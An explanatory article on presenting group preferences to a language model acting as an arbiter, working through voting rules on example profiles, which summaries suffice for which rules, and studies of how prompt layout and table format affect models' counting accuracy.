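# Presenting Full Ballots or Summaries to a Language Model That Decides for a Group

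## Ballots, voting rules and the arbiter's task

People can ask a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to choose for a group whose members disagree. For example, two friends may need to pick one restaurant, or a citizens' panel may need one statement that most of its members could sign. A model in this role, called an *arbiter*, reads a description of the members' preferences and picks one option for all of them. The role is older than language models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* opens with a "social planner" who has no stake in the outcome, knows how 21 voters rank four candidates, and must say who ought to win.

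Unlike the planner, an arbiter needs somebody to write the voters' preferences into a prompt, the text that the model receives. The same preferences can be presented as a list of votes, a set of head-to-head results, a paragraph of prose or a cast of characters. The arbiter may choose one option after reading the list and another after reading the paragraph, which looks incoherent to the group because nobody has changed their mind.

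An arbiter that changes its answer when it reads a summary paragraph instead of a list of ballots is sometimes incoherent. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) put a voting dilemma to 82 language models in two logically equivalent wordings, twenty times each. Option B drew 4.3% of the answers under one wording and 68.8% under the other. But those models were casting their own votes in a situation where the individual's interest conflicted with the group's. An arbiter's job is quite different, and the result doesn't show that wording explains every changed answer. An arbiter can also change its answer because the paragraph left out something that the list contained, or because nobody told it how to weigh eight people who love an option against eleven who rank it last. Telling these cases apart takes a little voting theory.

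### Profile 1 and its winners

A *ballot* is one person's ranking or ratings of the options, and a *profile* is the full set of a group's ballots. A *rule* is a fixed procedure that turns a profile into a winner. Take 21 voters and three options, A, B and C, and call the following set of ballots Profile 1:

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Short form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
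| 8 | A | B | C | ABC |
| 2 | B | A | C | BAC |
| 4 | B | C | A | BCA |
| 7 | C | B | A | CBA |

*Plurality* counts only first choices. A has 8, C has 7 and B has 6, so A wins, even though 11 of the 21 voters rank A last.

*Instant runoff*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as the Hare rule, works in rounds. An option wins if more than half of the voters rank it first. Otherwise the option with the fewest first choices drops out, each of its ballots passes to the highest-ranked option still in the race, and the count starts again. In Profile 1 no option has the 11 first choices needed for a majority, so B drops out with 6. The two BAC ballots pass to A, which then has 10. The four BCA ballots pass to C, which wins with 11.

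*Borda* gives points for every position on the ballot. With three options, a first place is worth 2 points, a second place 1 and a third place 0:

- A: 8 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 18
- B: 6 × 2 + 15 × 1 = 27
- C: 7 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 18

B wins easily, because every voter who doesn't put B first puts it second.

A *Condorcet winner* is an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority comparison. In Profile 1, B is the Condorcet winner because it beats A by 13 to 8 and C by 14 to 7. C beats A by 11 to 10, so A, the plurality winner, loses to both rivals. Borda pointed out in the 18th century that this can happen under plurality. Some profiles have no Condorcet winner. If three voters cast the ballots ABC, BCA and CAB, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A rule based on head-to-head contests therefore needs a way to choose a winner in such cases. The Copeland rule, for example, gives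 an option one point for each contest it wins and half a point for each tie. On Profile 1 it elects B with 2 points, against 1 for C and none for A.

A voting rule also needs a way to break ties. In *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*, Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) designed a test of language models as voters. They fix a priority order over the options in advance and treat it as part of each election. Without such an order, a rule can return two winners, and nobody can say whether a model's answer matches the rule. Profile 1 needs no tie-break because A and C tie on Borda points only for second place.

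*Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* (2026) describes a larger three-candidate election in which the rules split the same way as they do on these 21 ballots. A wins on first choices, and B wins the instant runoff by 240 to 230. C beats both of them head to head and has the most Borda points, with 510 against 450 for A and 430 for B.

### A right answer for each rule

When a prompt names a voting rule, the arbiter only has to compute the winner from the ballots, which is *rule execution*. An arbiter told to apply instant runoff to Profile 1 should answer C, and answering B would be a mistake. If the prompt asks only which option the group should choose, the ballots alone do not determine the winner, so any answer also involves choosing how to combine the preferences. This is *rule choice*, even if the arbiter had no particular rule in mind.

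Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, draws this distinction and gives a case small enough to check by eye. Two people rate five options from 0 to 10:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Second person | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |

C has the highest total, 10. D has the highest minimum score, 4, whereas the first person gives C only a 1. When the prompt let the model choose the method, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen 3.6 Plus recommended C, and Claude Sonnet 5 recommended D. None of the three miscounted. Du also told the models which of the two rules to apply, on 250 profiles where the rules produce different winners, and all three found the right winner in all 1,500 trials.

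There is a strong case that B should win Profile 1, but it depends on a view about how preferences ought to count, which the ballots do not contain. B beats each rival, wins on Borda points, and is ranked last by no voter. *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* notes that many social choice theorists (people who study how to combine preferences) regard an instant-runoff result as sub-optimal if it does not elect the Condorcet winner. Someone who thinks a winner needs a solid core of enthusiasts can object that B has the fewest first choices of the three.

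The two standards that favour B don't always agree with each other either. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of 21 voters, one candidate wins every head-to-head contest, the closest by 11 to 10, but another has more Borda points, 44 to 38. Condorcet and Borda began the argument over which of the two should win, and the encyclopedia describes it as unsettled. It adds that the main results of voting theory suggest no single method is best in all situations.

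Each of the three options in Profile 1 wins under some reasonable rule, so a tester can't conclude from a single answer that the arbiter made an error. Profile 1 is a *conflict profile*, one on which the rules under study pick different winners. On an *agreement profile*, they all pick the same winner, and any other answer needs an explanation. The explanation may be that the arbiter followed a rule the tester left off the list.

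### The same ballots in four formats

A *format* is the way in which a prompt presents a profile. To give the simulated people something to care about, suppose that a neighbourhood must choose between a car park (A), a garden (B) and a playground (C) for an empty lot. Profile 1 might then reach the arbiter in any of these ways:

| Format | What the arbiter reads |
|---|---|
| Ballot list | Voter 1: A > B > C. Voter 2: A > B > C. And so on for 21 lines, or four lines of *grouped ballots* such as "8 voters: A > B > C". |
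| Pairwise tally | B over A, 13 to 8. B over C, 14 to 7. C over A, 11 to 10. |
| Prose summary | The car park has the largest group of committed supporters, but slightly more than half of the residents like it least. The playground has almost as many first choices and divides people in much the same way. The garden is few people's favourite and nobody's last choice. |
| Simulated people | Ruth, 61, runs a shop beside the lot and wants her customers to be able to park. Dev, 29, has two small children and no car. And so on for 19 more residents. |

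All four are accurate accounts of the group, but they require different work from the arbiter. With the ballot list, it has to count the ballots itself. With the pairwise tally, much of the counting is already done. The prose summary contains no numbers, and its writer chose which facts to put first. The simulated people come with no ballots, so the arbiter must guess how Ruth and Dev would rank a garden before it can combine their rankings.

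Researchers already use such prompts. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, asked a GPT model to pick the best consensus statement from 20 statements on a political topic. In one version the model received the statements alone. Another version added complete rankings by 20 voters. A further one replaced the rankings with short descriptions of the same voters: age, sex, race, education, occupation, political views and religion. (The voters were themselves simulated; a language model had produced their rankings from longer descriptions.)

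### Why the answer changes

Suppose an arbiter answers C after reading the ballot list, then gives a different answer after reading another format. The change could have three different explanations.

The new format may have removed information. The pairwise tally does not contain the number of first choices, so nobody could work out the plurality or instant-runoff winner from it. The tally is enough to compute Borda scores, because an option's Borda score is the sum of its votes in the head-to-head contests (B's 27 is 13 + 14). *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) makes the same point in general terms. An arbiter that had been following instant runoff has to do something else when it gets only the tally, so it would be unfair to call the change a failure.

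The arbiter may instead have miscounted. A *counting error* is a wrong total or a misread ballot, whatever rule the arbiter is applying, and some formats make it more likely than others. In *The Pitfalls of Growing Group Complexity* (2025), Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile gave models named rules to apply and measured task size as the number of group members times the number of items. One model, Phi4, was almost always right up to 80 ratings, and accuracy fell more generally from about 100. Profile 1, with 63 entries, is a modest task by that measure. The newer models in Du's diagnostic made no errors, but the profiles had only ten ratings, so the result is weak evidence about long lists.

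How much a miscount matters depends on the rule. If an arbiter misreads one BCA ballot as BAC, A wins the instant runoff in Profile 1 by 11 to 10. One misread ballot can also overturn the plurality result. The arbiter would have to misread at least three ballots before B lost its Borda win or its place as Condorcet winner.

The remaining possibility is that the arbiter had all the information it needed and counted correctly, but combined the preferences differently. A pairwise tally highlights majorities and may nudge the choice towards B, while a list that opens with eight identical ABC ballots may nudge it towards A. Du found a similar effect when he presented the same ratings once as abstract options and once as restaurants, without naming a rule. Both versions gave the same information about the ratings, but GPT-5.6 Sol changed its choice in 15.2% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 20.0%.

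Those figures need a baseline, however, because language models do not always give the same answer to the same prompt. The *repeat rate* is how often the answer changes when the same prompt is run again. In Du's test it was 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 20.4% for Claude Sonnet 5. The restaurant wording may therefore have affected GPT's answers, but Claude's answers changed about as often when the wording stayed the same. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), a study of how gain and loss wording affects models' advice on high-stakes decisions, likewise distinguishes stability on the same input from stability across equivalent presentations. It also warns that consistency does not prove quality. An arbiter that always picked the first option on the list, for example, would have a repeat rate of zero however poor its choices were.

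These explanations can produce the same output. If the arbiter moves from C to A when the format changes, it may have kept to instant runoff and misread one ballot, or it may have read every ballot correctly and gone by first choices instead. Asking the same arbiter to apply instant runoff by name, in both formats, helps to separate the two. If it returns C each time, a misread ballot becomes a much less likely explanation.

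The consensus experiment shows the difficulty on real output. Chooi and colleagues scored each selected statement by how well it protects minorities of every size from statements they would want to veto, with zero as the best score. They report that adding rankings or descriptions of the voters slightly worsened the model's choices, but the averages are more mixed, since the rankings made the score worse on three topics and better on the other three. The score worsened most on the Electoral College, where the mean rose from 0.0048 with the statements alone to 0.0365 with the rankings. Miscounting is a plausible cause, because 20 rankings of 20 statements give the model 400 entries to track. But the prompt asked for a "consensus/bridging" statement without naming a rule, and the score reflects one particular view of what a group is owed. Plurality, which software computed without error from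 the same kind of 20-by-20 sample, averaged 0.0460 on that topic. An arbiter that read all 400 entries correctly and then chose by first choices would therefore have scored worse than the model in the experiment.

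## Deciding what information a summary must keep

A summary of a profile is sufficient for a rule if every profile that fits the summary has the same winner under that rule. Two profiles with the same summary but different winners are enough to show that the summary is insufficient. Nobody could then apply the rule reliably from the summary alone, even with perfect arithmetic.

The three profiles below, each with 21 voters, give a tester most of the counterexamples they need. Profile 1 is the neighbourhood vote in which plurality elects A, instant runoff elects C and Borda elects B.

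| Ranking | Profile 1 | Profile 2 | Profile 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| ACB | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| BAC | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| BCA | 4 | 7 | 0 |
| CAB | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| CBA | 7 | 4 | 0 |

### Fishburn's classes

In 1977 Peter Fishburn sorted voting rules by how much they take from head-to-head contests. De Donder, Le Breton and Truchon (2000), in *Choosing from a weighted tournament*, set out his three classes:

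| Class | What the rule needs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Which option wins each contest | Copeland |
| C2 | The size of each majority as well | Borda; Kramer–Simpson, which elects the option whose worst head-to-head result is least bad |
| C3 | Something that the tallies do not contain | Plurality, instant runoff |

Copeland is in C1 because it only counts pairwise wins, but Borda needs more information. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* has an example with five people and three colours, in which two people rank red, green, blue and three rank blue, red, green. Blue beats both other colours by 3 to 2 and red beats green by 5 to 0, but red wins under Borda with 7 points to blue's 6 and green's 2. If all five people had ranked blue, red, green, every pairwise contest would have had the same winner, but Borda would have elected blue. A list of pairwise winners is therefore not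 enough to determine the Borda winner.

The size of each head-to-head majority is enough information to calculate Borda scores. A ballot gives an option one point for each option ranked below it, and it also counts as one head-to-head vote against each of those lower-ranked options. An option's Borda score is therefore the sum of its head-to-head votes.

Profile 2 shows that plurality and instant runoff are in C3. It differs from Profile 1 in six ballots. Three ABC voters have moved C above B, and three CBA voters have moved B above C. These changes cancel out in the contest between B and C and affect no other contest, so both profiles have the same pairwise tally. But the first choices are now 9 for B, 8 for A and 4 for C, so B wins under plurality. In the instant runoff, C drops out, its four ballots pass to B, and B beats A by 13 to 8.

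The same tally therefore fits both a profile on which the rules pick three different winners and one on which plurality, instant runoff, Borda and Copeland all pick B. An arbiter that sees only the tally cannot tell which kind of profile the group has.

A rule is in C3 if it needs information the tally lacks, however little. The numbering of the classes is slightly misleading, because it suggests that C3 rules need the most data. Plurality, for example, is in C3 but needs only one number per option.

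De Donder and colleagues define C2 by margins ("B beats A by 5"), whereas Fishburn used the separate counts ("13 to 8"). The two are equivalent if the reader knows how many people voted. A prompt that gives only margins should also state the number of voters, because a lead of 5 among 21 people is very different from a lead of 5 among 5.

A rule that uses only margins must pick the same winner for Profiles 1 and 2. Ding, Holliday and Pacuit (2025), in *Characterizations of voting rules based on majority margins*, call this a mathematically natural property but think it less clear that a good voting rule should have it. B has 6 first places and no last places in Profile 1, and 9 first places and 3 last places in Profile 2. Someone who cares about enthusiasm, or about sparing everyone their worst option, could reasonably treat the two groups differently.

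*Minimax rank*, for instance, elects the option whose lowest position on any ballot is highest. B wins Profile 1 because nobody ranks it below second. In Profile 2, every option is last on somebody's ballot, so the tie-break decides. An arbiter given only the tally cannot reason this way, so whoever picks the format has already partly chosen the rule.

### First-choice counts and other partial summaries

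First-choice counts have the opposite weakness. Profile 3 has the same counts as Profile 1, with 8 for A, 6 for B and 7 for C, so plurality elects A in both. But in Profile 3, every voter who doesn't rank A first ranks it second. A therefore beats B by 15 to 6 and C by 14 to 7, making it the Condorcet winner. In Profile 1, A loses to both. A also wins Profile 3 under Borda, with 29 points, and under instant runoff, where all six of B's ballots transfer to A.

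The counts are more informative if one option has over half of the first choices, because that option wins under plurality and instant runoff and is the Condorcet winner. It may still lose under Borda, as blue does in the colour example.

With three options, the three first-choice counts and three pairwise counts together contain everything in the grouped ballots. The voters who prefer A to B are those who put A first plus those who rank CAB, and the voters who prefer A to C are those who put A first plus those who rank BAC. In Profile 1, 8 voters prefer A to B and 10 prefer A to C. Subtracting A's 8 first choices from each total leaves no CAB voters and 2 BAC voters. The same subtraction for B and C gives the number of voters with each of the other rankings.

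This stops working at four options. Suppose that 15 people vote, with five ABCD ballots, four BCAD, four CBAD and two that put D first. Compare two versions of the ballots that start with D:

- If they are DABC and DCBA, D drops out first and its ballots pass to A and C. B is then last with 4, and its ballots give C a 9 to 6 win over A.
- If they are DACB and DBCA, D's ballots pass to A and B. C is then last with 4, and B wins by 9 to 6.

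Both versions have the same first-choice counts. They also have the same pairwise tallies, because the two D voters cancel each other out on every pair among A, B and C. In general, running an instant runoff from a summary requires the first-choice counts for every set of options that might still be in the race.

Another summary is a table of how many voters put each option in each position. This is enough to compute plurality, Borda and minimax rank, but not head-to-head results. For example, three voters who rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB produce the same table as three who rank them ACB, BAC and CBA, since each option appears once in each position, but every head-to-head result is reversed.

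In the table below, "yes" means the summary is always enough to find the winner, given the rule's tie-break, and "no" means it sometimes isn't.

| Summary | Plurality | Instant runoff | Borda | Copeland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballot list or grouped ballots | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| First-choice counts | Yes | No | No | No |
| Who wins each contest | No | No | No | Yes |
| Pairwise tally | No | No | Yes | Yes |
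| Position table | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| First-choice counts and pairwise tally | Yes | Up to three options | Yes | Yes |

A summary that contains only Borda scores keeps even less information than a tally. The scores of 7, 6 and 2 in the colour example would also arise if three people ranked red, blue, green, one ranked blue, red, green and one ranked green, blue, red. A majority of that group puts red first, whereas a majority of the original group puts blue first. The writer of a prose summary can leave out any of this information.

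### Grouped ballots

Grouped ballots discard only the link between each ballot and the person who cast it. Many rules don't use that link, so exchanging two people's ballots doesn't change the result. Social choice theorists call these rules *anonymous*. Chevaleyre, Lang and Maudet (2026) point out in *Voting Compilation Revisited* that for all anonymous rules, a profile amounts to the number of voters behind each ranking.

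No shorter summary works for every anonymous rule. The paper's example is the *modal rule*, which elects the top option on the most common ballot. On Profile 1 the most common ballot is ABC, with 8 voters, so A wins. On Profile 2 it is BCA, with 7, so B wins. If more ballots may arrive, applying this rule requires the exact number of voters for every ranking.

Grouping loses necessary information if voters are not meant to count equally. The group may want the shopkeeper next to the empty lot to have a veto, or a company may give its members votes in proportion to their shares. The list then has to keep names or weights. One remedy is to group only people with the same ranking and the same weight.

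With m options there are m! possible rankings (m × (m − 1) × … × 1), so grouped ballots need at most m! lines. The table compares this limit with the length of other summaries:

| Summary | 3 options | 5 options | 8 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-choice counts, one line per option | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Pairwise tally, one line per pair | 3 | 10 | 28 |
| First choices for every set of two or more remaining options | 4 | 26 | 247 |
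| Grouped ballots, at most | 6 | 120 | 40,320 |

With three options, six lines, one for each possible ranking, can represent any number of voters, so there is little reason to use anything shorter. Four options need at most 24 lines, which is still manageable. With eight options, a thousand voters could each submit a different ranking, and grouping identical ballots would not shorten the list. A real group would probably agree more than that, but a tester can count the distinct rankings before deciding how to present the ballots.

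The choice between full ballots and a summary therefore depends more on the number of options than on the number of voters. Small groups are an exception, because their full ballots never take more lines than the group has members. In the consensus experiment with 20 voters and 20 statements, the full ballots took 20 long lines. A pairwise tally would have taken 190 short lines and would not have shown voters' first choices.

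### Compilation complexity

Voting theory has a more exact measure of how much information each rule needs. In *Compiling the Votes of a Subelectorate*, Chevaleyre, Lang and colleagues (2009) considered elections in which some voters have cast their ballots and others will vote later. They defined a rule's *compilation complexity* as the least space needed to store the early ballots and still find the winner once the rest arrive.

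The definition depends on the late ballots. Without them, as the 2026 paper notes, the smallest sufficient summary for almost any rule is just the winner's name, and an arbiter given only that would have nothing to decide.

An arbiter faces the same problem as with late ballots when someone splits a long profile into batches, has each batch summarised separately, and then combines the summaries. Each summary must contain enough information to be combined with the others. Chevaleyre and colleagues give a simple case in which it doesn't. Two of three voters prefer a to b, and the summary records only that a beats b. Two more ballots then arrive, both for b, so b should win by 3 to 2. But the same summary would fit three early voters who all preferred a, and then a would win by 3 to 2. A bare list of who beats whom is therefore not enough if more votes may come, even for Copeland, which needs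 only that list once voting is over. Until then, Copeland needs the full tally.

Two sets of early ballots are equivalent if adding the same later ballots to each always produces the same winner. Compilation complexity is the base-2 logarithm of the number of non-equivalent sets, rounded up to a whole number of bits. Under plurality, two sets of the same size are equivalent exactly when their first-choice counts match. There are 253 ways to divide 21 first choices among three options, so plurality needs 8 bits.

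The table gives the general results for n early voters and m options. The formulas for plurality, Borda and Copeland are accurate up to a constant factor, and the one for instant runoff gives a range.

| Rule | What to store | Space in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | First-choice counts | m log(1 + n/m) + n log(1 + m/n) |
| Borda | Borda scores | m log(mn) |
| Copeland | Pairwise tally | m² log n |
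| Instant runoff | First-choice counts for every set of remaining options | Between 2^m log(1 + n/2^m) + n log(1 + 2^m/n) and m times that amount |

For anonymous rules in general, Chevaleyre and colleagues give an upper limit of n log(m!) or m! log n bits, whichever is smaller. Listing every ballot takes n log(m!) bits, and keeping a count for every possible ranking takes m! log n bits.

The size of each stored count grows only logarithmically with the number of voters, so doubling a large electorate adds about one bit per count. Adding an option increases the size of the summary much more under some rules. It roughly doubles the number of sets of options that a summary for instant runoff must cover, and going from eight options to nine multiplies the number of possible rankings by nine.

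For 21 voters and three options, the differences in size are small. A Borda summary takes at most 11 bits, a pairwise tally at most 14, and the complete grouped ballots 17. Instant runoff also needs 17, because with three options its first-choice counts and head-to-head results determine all the grouped ballots. Listing the ballots in order, so that each can be traced to a voter, would take 55 bits.

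These figures help show what a summary must contain, but they are a poor measure of how hard a prompt is to read, because a prompt is text, which takes far more space than the minimum number of bits. Compilation complexity also leaves out the work of producing the summary, such as adding up each candidate's points to reduce the ballots to Borda scores, and the work of finding the winner from it.

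Short summaries are also easier to check, which was one of the reasons for studying the question in 2009. If each polling station publishes its first-choice counts or Borda scores, any voter can add them up and check the result. Checking is much harder if the stations must publish a count for every possible ranking. A group that hands a decision to an arbiter may also want to be able to check the result, and its members can check a tally of ten lines more easily than a list of 120 rankings.

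The options may also change after the summary is written. If the council rules out the garden (B), the pairwise tally for Profile 1 still shows that the playground beats the car park by 11 to 10. First-choice counts are no longer enough, because they don't show which remaining option the garden's six supporters prefer. Profile 3 has the same first-choice counts, but there the car park would win by 14 to 7. Chevaleyre and colleagues mention that the information a rule needs could also be defined by assuming that the options may change, rather than that late votes may arrive. They expect the two definitions to give very different answers.

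### What rankings already leave out

Even a complete list of ballots is a summary of what people want. A ranking shows that a voter prefers A to B but not by how much. Moulin, in *Voting and Social Choice*, describes the standard model of preferences as deliberately leaving out intensity.

Suppose that the voters in Profile 1 had rated the options from 0 to 10. Everyone gives their first choice 10 and their last choice 0, but their ratings for the middle option could be high or low:

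| Rating of each voter's second choice | Total for A | Total for B | Total for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 98 | 195 | 106 |
| 1 | 82 | 75 | 74 |

The rankings are identical in both cases, but if the group wants the highest total rating, it should choose B in the first case and A in the second. No rule or arbiter given only the rankings can get both right.

*Optimal Social Choice Functions* (Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues, 2012) measures the possible loss. It assumes that each option has a numerical *utility* for each person, which is how much the option is worth to them, and that rankings are only a stand-in for these numbers. The *distortion* of a choice is the total utility of the best option divided by that of the chosen one, using whichever utilities fit the rankings and make this ratio largest. If the group in the table chose A when the middle ratings were 9, the ratio would be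 195/98, or about 2. If it chose B when the middle ratings were 1, the ratio would be 82/75, or about 1.1. The distortion of either choice could be higher than these ratios because other utilities also fit the rankings.

They show that for some profiles, any rule has a distortion of at least the order of √m, even if it can choose at random among the options. They also describe a randomised rule that comes close to this limit on every profile. Rules that always give the same answer to the same ballots do much worse unless one restricts the possible utilities.

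The average case is better. If each person's utilities are drawn independently from a uniform distribution over an interval, the Borda winner has the highest expected total utility of any choice based on rankings. This gives some support to Borda, and so to the pairwise tally as a format, but only if the group wants to maximise total utility and its preferences resemble that distribution. The preferences in the table do not, because every voter is nearly indifferent between two options.

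A group may still have practical reasons to collect rankings instead of ratings. Boutilier and colleagues point out that people find it hard to put numbers on how much they value something, and that most find it easier to compare options. They also acknowledge that adding up utilities assumes that one person's numbers mean the same as another's. A resident who rates an option 9 may be no more enthusiastic about it than one who rates it 6.

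If ratings already exist, converting them to rankings before writing the prompt loses information. In Du's example with two people and five options, C had the highest total rating and D had the highest minimum, but rankings would not show either fact. Grouping identical ballots helps less with ratings than with rankings, since whole-number ratings from 0 to 10 allow 1,331 different ballots for three options and 161,051 for five. A summary for a named rule can still be very short, because one total per option is enough to find C and one minimum per option is enough to find D.

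## Laying out full ballots in the prompt

A prompt that contains every ballot can arrange them in several ways. The arrangement may change a language model's answer even though the information is the same, because each arrangement puts different numbers next to each other, and voting rules differ in which numbers must be considered together.

### Four layouts

Profile 1, the neighbourhood vote on a car park (A), a garden (B) and a playground (C), can go into a prompt in any of these layouts:

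| Layout | How it begins | What stands together |
|---|---|---|
| One entry per voter | Voter 1: A > B > C. Voter 2: A > B > C. | One person's whole ranking |
| One list per option | A: 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and so on | The places that all the voters gave one option |
| Table | A top row with the names A, B and C, then "1, 2, 3" for the first voter | One person's places, without the option names |
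| Grouped ballots | 8 voters: A > B > C. 2 voters: B > A > C. | A ranking and the number of people who hold it |

A separate list for each option suits any rule that scores options one at a time. For Borda, the arbiter can add up the places in each list, which gives 45 for A, 36 for B and 45 for C. A low total means high places, so B wins. For minimax rank, the arbiter needs only the largest number in each list. If the ballots are ratings, it can also find each option's total and minimum from that option's list alone.

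Instant runoff is much more awkward in this layout. When B drops out, the arbiter has to find B's six supporters, who are the 9th to 14th entries in B's list, and then compare the same six entries in the lists for A and C. Two of them go to A and four to C, so C wins. If the arbiter slips by one place and reads the 8th to 13th entries, three go to each and A wins by 11 to 10. With one entry per voter, the next choice on "B > C > A" comes straight after B, so the arbiter doesn't have to align anything. Head-to-head contests are also awkward with lists per option, because they compare two options on the same ballot.

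A language model receives a table as a string of text, usually written row by row, so a table with one row per voter is much like a list with one entry per voter. The table is shorter, but the option names may be far from the numbers they belong to.

Grouped ballots keep all the information an anonymous rule needs and replace most of the counting with simple arithmetic. PrefLib, an online library of preference data, has standard file types for rankings. RDocumentation describes software that reads these files into a table with one row per ranking, starting with its frequency. The arbiter might, however, treat each line as one voter. On Profile 1, that would give B two first choices and A and C one each, so an arbiter that answers B under plurality may have ignored the group sizes.

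### An experiment with three layouts

In *The Pitfalls of Growing Group Complexity*, Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile generated 1,000 fictitious groups of 2, 4 or 8 people, with random ratings from 0 to 10 for 5, 10, 25 or 50 items. Each prompt explained one of four rules:

- *Additive Utilitarian* picks the item with the highest total.
- *Approval Voting* picks the item with the most ratings above a threshold.
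- *Least Misery* picks the item whose lowest rating is highest.
- *Most Pleasure* picks the item with the highest single rating.

They tested versions of Mistral, Llama, Gemma and Phi4 with 7 to 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a local computer. All four were *quantised*, meaning their internal numbers were stored at reduced precision to save memory. With one list per item, Phi4 was right in 83% of groups, Mistral in 73%, and Llama and Gemma in 56% each. Accuracy fell for all four models from about 100 ratings onward.

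The researchers then compared layouts, using only Phi4 and the 245 groups with 50 items. The table gives the share of correct answers:

| Ratings in the prompt | One list per item | One entry per user | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (2 people) | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| 200 (4 people) | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| 400 (8 people) | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.40 |

Lists per item clearly beat entries per user. Their lead over the table is less certain, since each row of results comes from only about 80 groups. The 8-point gap at 200 ratings amounts to about six groups, and at 400 ratings there is no gap.

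All four rules work item by item, and the lists keep each item's ratings together. With entries per user, Phi4 had to collect the ratings for each of the fifty items from up to eight places. But the table scatters the ratings in the same way, and in the larger groups Phi4 did much better with the table than with the user entries, so scattering can't be the whole explanation. The user entries were dictionaries, which pair each value with a name. If the names were those of the items, they appeared up to 400 times instead of 50, and the extra text may have contributed to the worse results.

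### How far the result carries

The scoring was lenient because it counted an answer as correct if it shared at least one item with the list of tied winners, which helps models that name too many items. Mistral named 3.80 items on average when the true lists averaged 2.87, but Phi4 named only 2.36.

Ties also make lucky guesses more likely. Suppose every whole number from 0 to 10 was equally likely as a rating. In a group of eight, an item would then have a 53% chance of getting at least one 10, so about 27 of the 50 items would tie under Most Pleasure, and a random pick would be right about half the time. Averaged over the four rules, random picks would score roughly 0.15, which is close to Phi4's 0.16 with user entries at 400 ratings. Ties may also partly explain why the models did best on Most Pleasure, at 0.82, and worst on Least Misery, at 0.58.

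A tester can avoid this by putting the tie-break rule in the prompt. Instant runoff may need one in any round. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues use their priority order there too. If several options tie for the fewest first choices, they eliminate the one lowest in the order.

A harder problem in choosing a layout is that none of the four rules requires comparing the same voter's rankings or ratings of different options. Instant runoff and Copeland do, so the result is good evidence for Borda or a total of ratings but provides little evidence for those two rules.

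The groups were also unusual in having few people and many items. Each list held at most eight numbers, whereas Profile 1 would need three lists of 21. Ma, Chithanar and colleagues (2026) show why this difference could matter in *Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve*. They wrote the same tables of 256 cells either row by row or column by column, with each column's name beside its values. Three models of about 3 billion parameters each had to find the row with a given value in one column and report its value in another.

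The column layout was better by 35 to 59 percentage points with 4 rows and 64 columns, while the row layout was better by 42 to 54 points with 64 rows and 4 columns. When one model read the 64-row table column by column, it answered from the correct column 77% of the time but from the correct row only 7% of the time.

If rows are voters and columns are options, the groups with 50 items resemble the wide tables, and a large electorate choosing among a few options resembles the tall ones. A model that keeps track of the column but loses the row would mix up voters, which would also ruin an instant runoff laid out as one list per option. One entry per voter seems likely to work better there, but the experiment tested very small models on looking up a single cell, and an election requires much more than that.

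Ma and colleagues also labeled each record individually, as in "Red=apple", and asked which value two groups shared. With 16 values per group, one model answered correctly 33% of the time when each group's records were listed together and 11% when they were fully mixed. So adding a voter's number to every entry might help with alignment, but it probably wouldn't make up for scattering the entries.

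### Table formats and newer models

Most recent work on tables instead keeps the rows and columns fixed and changes the *markup*, meaning the symbols that separate the entries. These are commas in CSV, vertical bars in Markdown, tags in HTML, and named fields in JSON.

The table format seems to matter less for stronger models. *MMTU* (2025), a benchmark of 25 kinds of table task, found that GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before answering, were not very sensitive to the choice between Markdown, CSV and JSON. JSON helped two models that don't reason at length, mainly because it makes clear which column each value belongs to. All four models became less accurate as tables grew longer.

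Kim, Kang and Jung (2026), in *LTEM*, tested five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on lookup, counting, comparison and aggregation questions about mostly small tables. Average accuracy was 0.812 with HTML, 0.810 with Markdown, 0.808 with CSV and 0.777 with LaTeX, a typesetting language. An average table took 149 tokens (the units of text a model reads) in CSV and 392 in HTML. The HTML, Markdown and CSV scores may be close partly because the questions were easy, since the researchers kept a question only if two small models both gave the expected answer.

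*Structured Context Engineering for File-Native Agentic Systems* (McMillan, 2026) likewise found no significant overall effect of format when 11 models wrote database queries. For five of the six models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the best and worst formats differed by 1.6 to 5.4 points. The gap was 12.2 points for the sixth, Claude Haiku 4.5, and 9.8 to 20.1 points for the five open models.

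No markup format is best on every test. HTML came last in *MMTU*, but it was the best format for most models in *TeleTables* (2026), which uses telecom tables, and for 7 of 11 agents in *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), which uses office documents. *TABQAWORLD* (2026) found that JSON helped with looking up values but did worse on ordered computations over several rows, the kind an instant runoff requires.

The grouping of ballots may still matter. Switching from CSV to JSON keeps each voter's entries together, but listing entries by option instead of by voter separates them. A tester using a current model can reasonably worry less about markup, but should still compare the two groupings.

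### Solved examples

The largest improvement in *The Pitfalls of Growing Group Complexity* came from adding examples to the prompt rather than changing its layout. The researchers added three groups with 50 items each, one for each group size, and gave the correct answer under the prompt's rule without showing any working. Phi4's accuracy on the 245 groups rose from 0.57 to 0.85. It was 0.93 at 100 ratings, 0.92 at 200 and 0.71 at 400. Accuracy was 0.59 when the researchers asked for an explanation of the result and 0.53 when they replaced the item labels with film titles.

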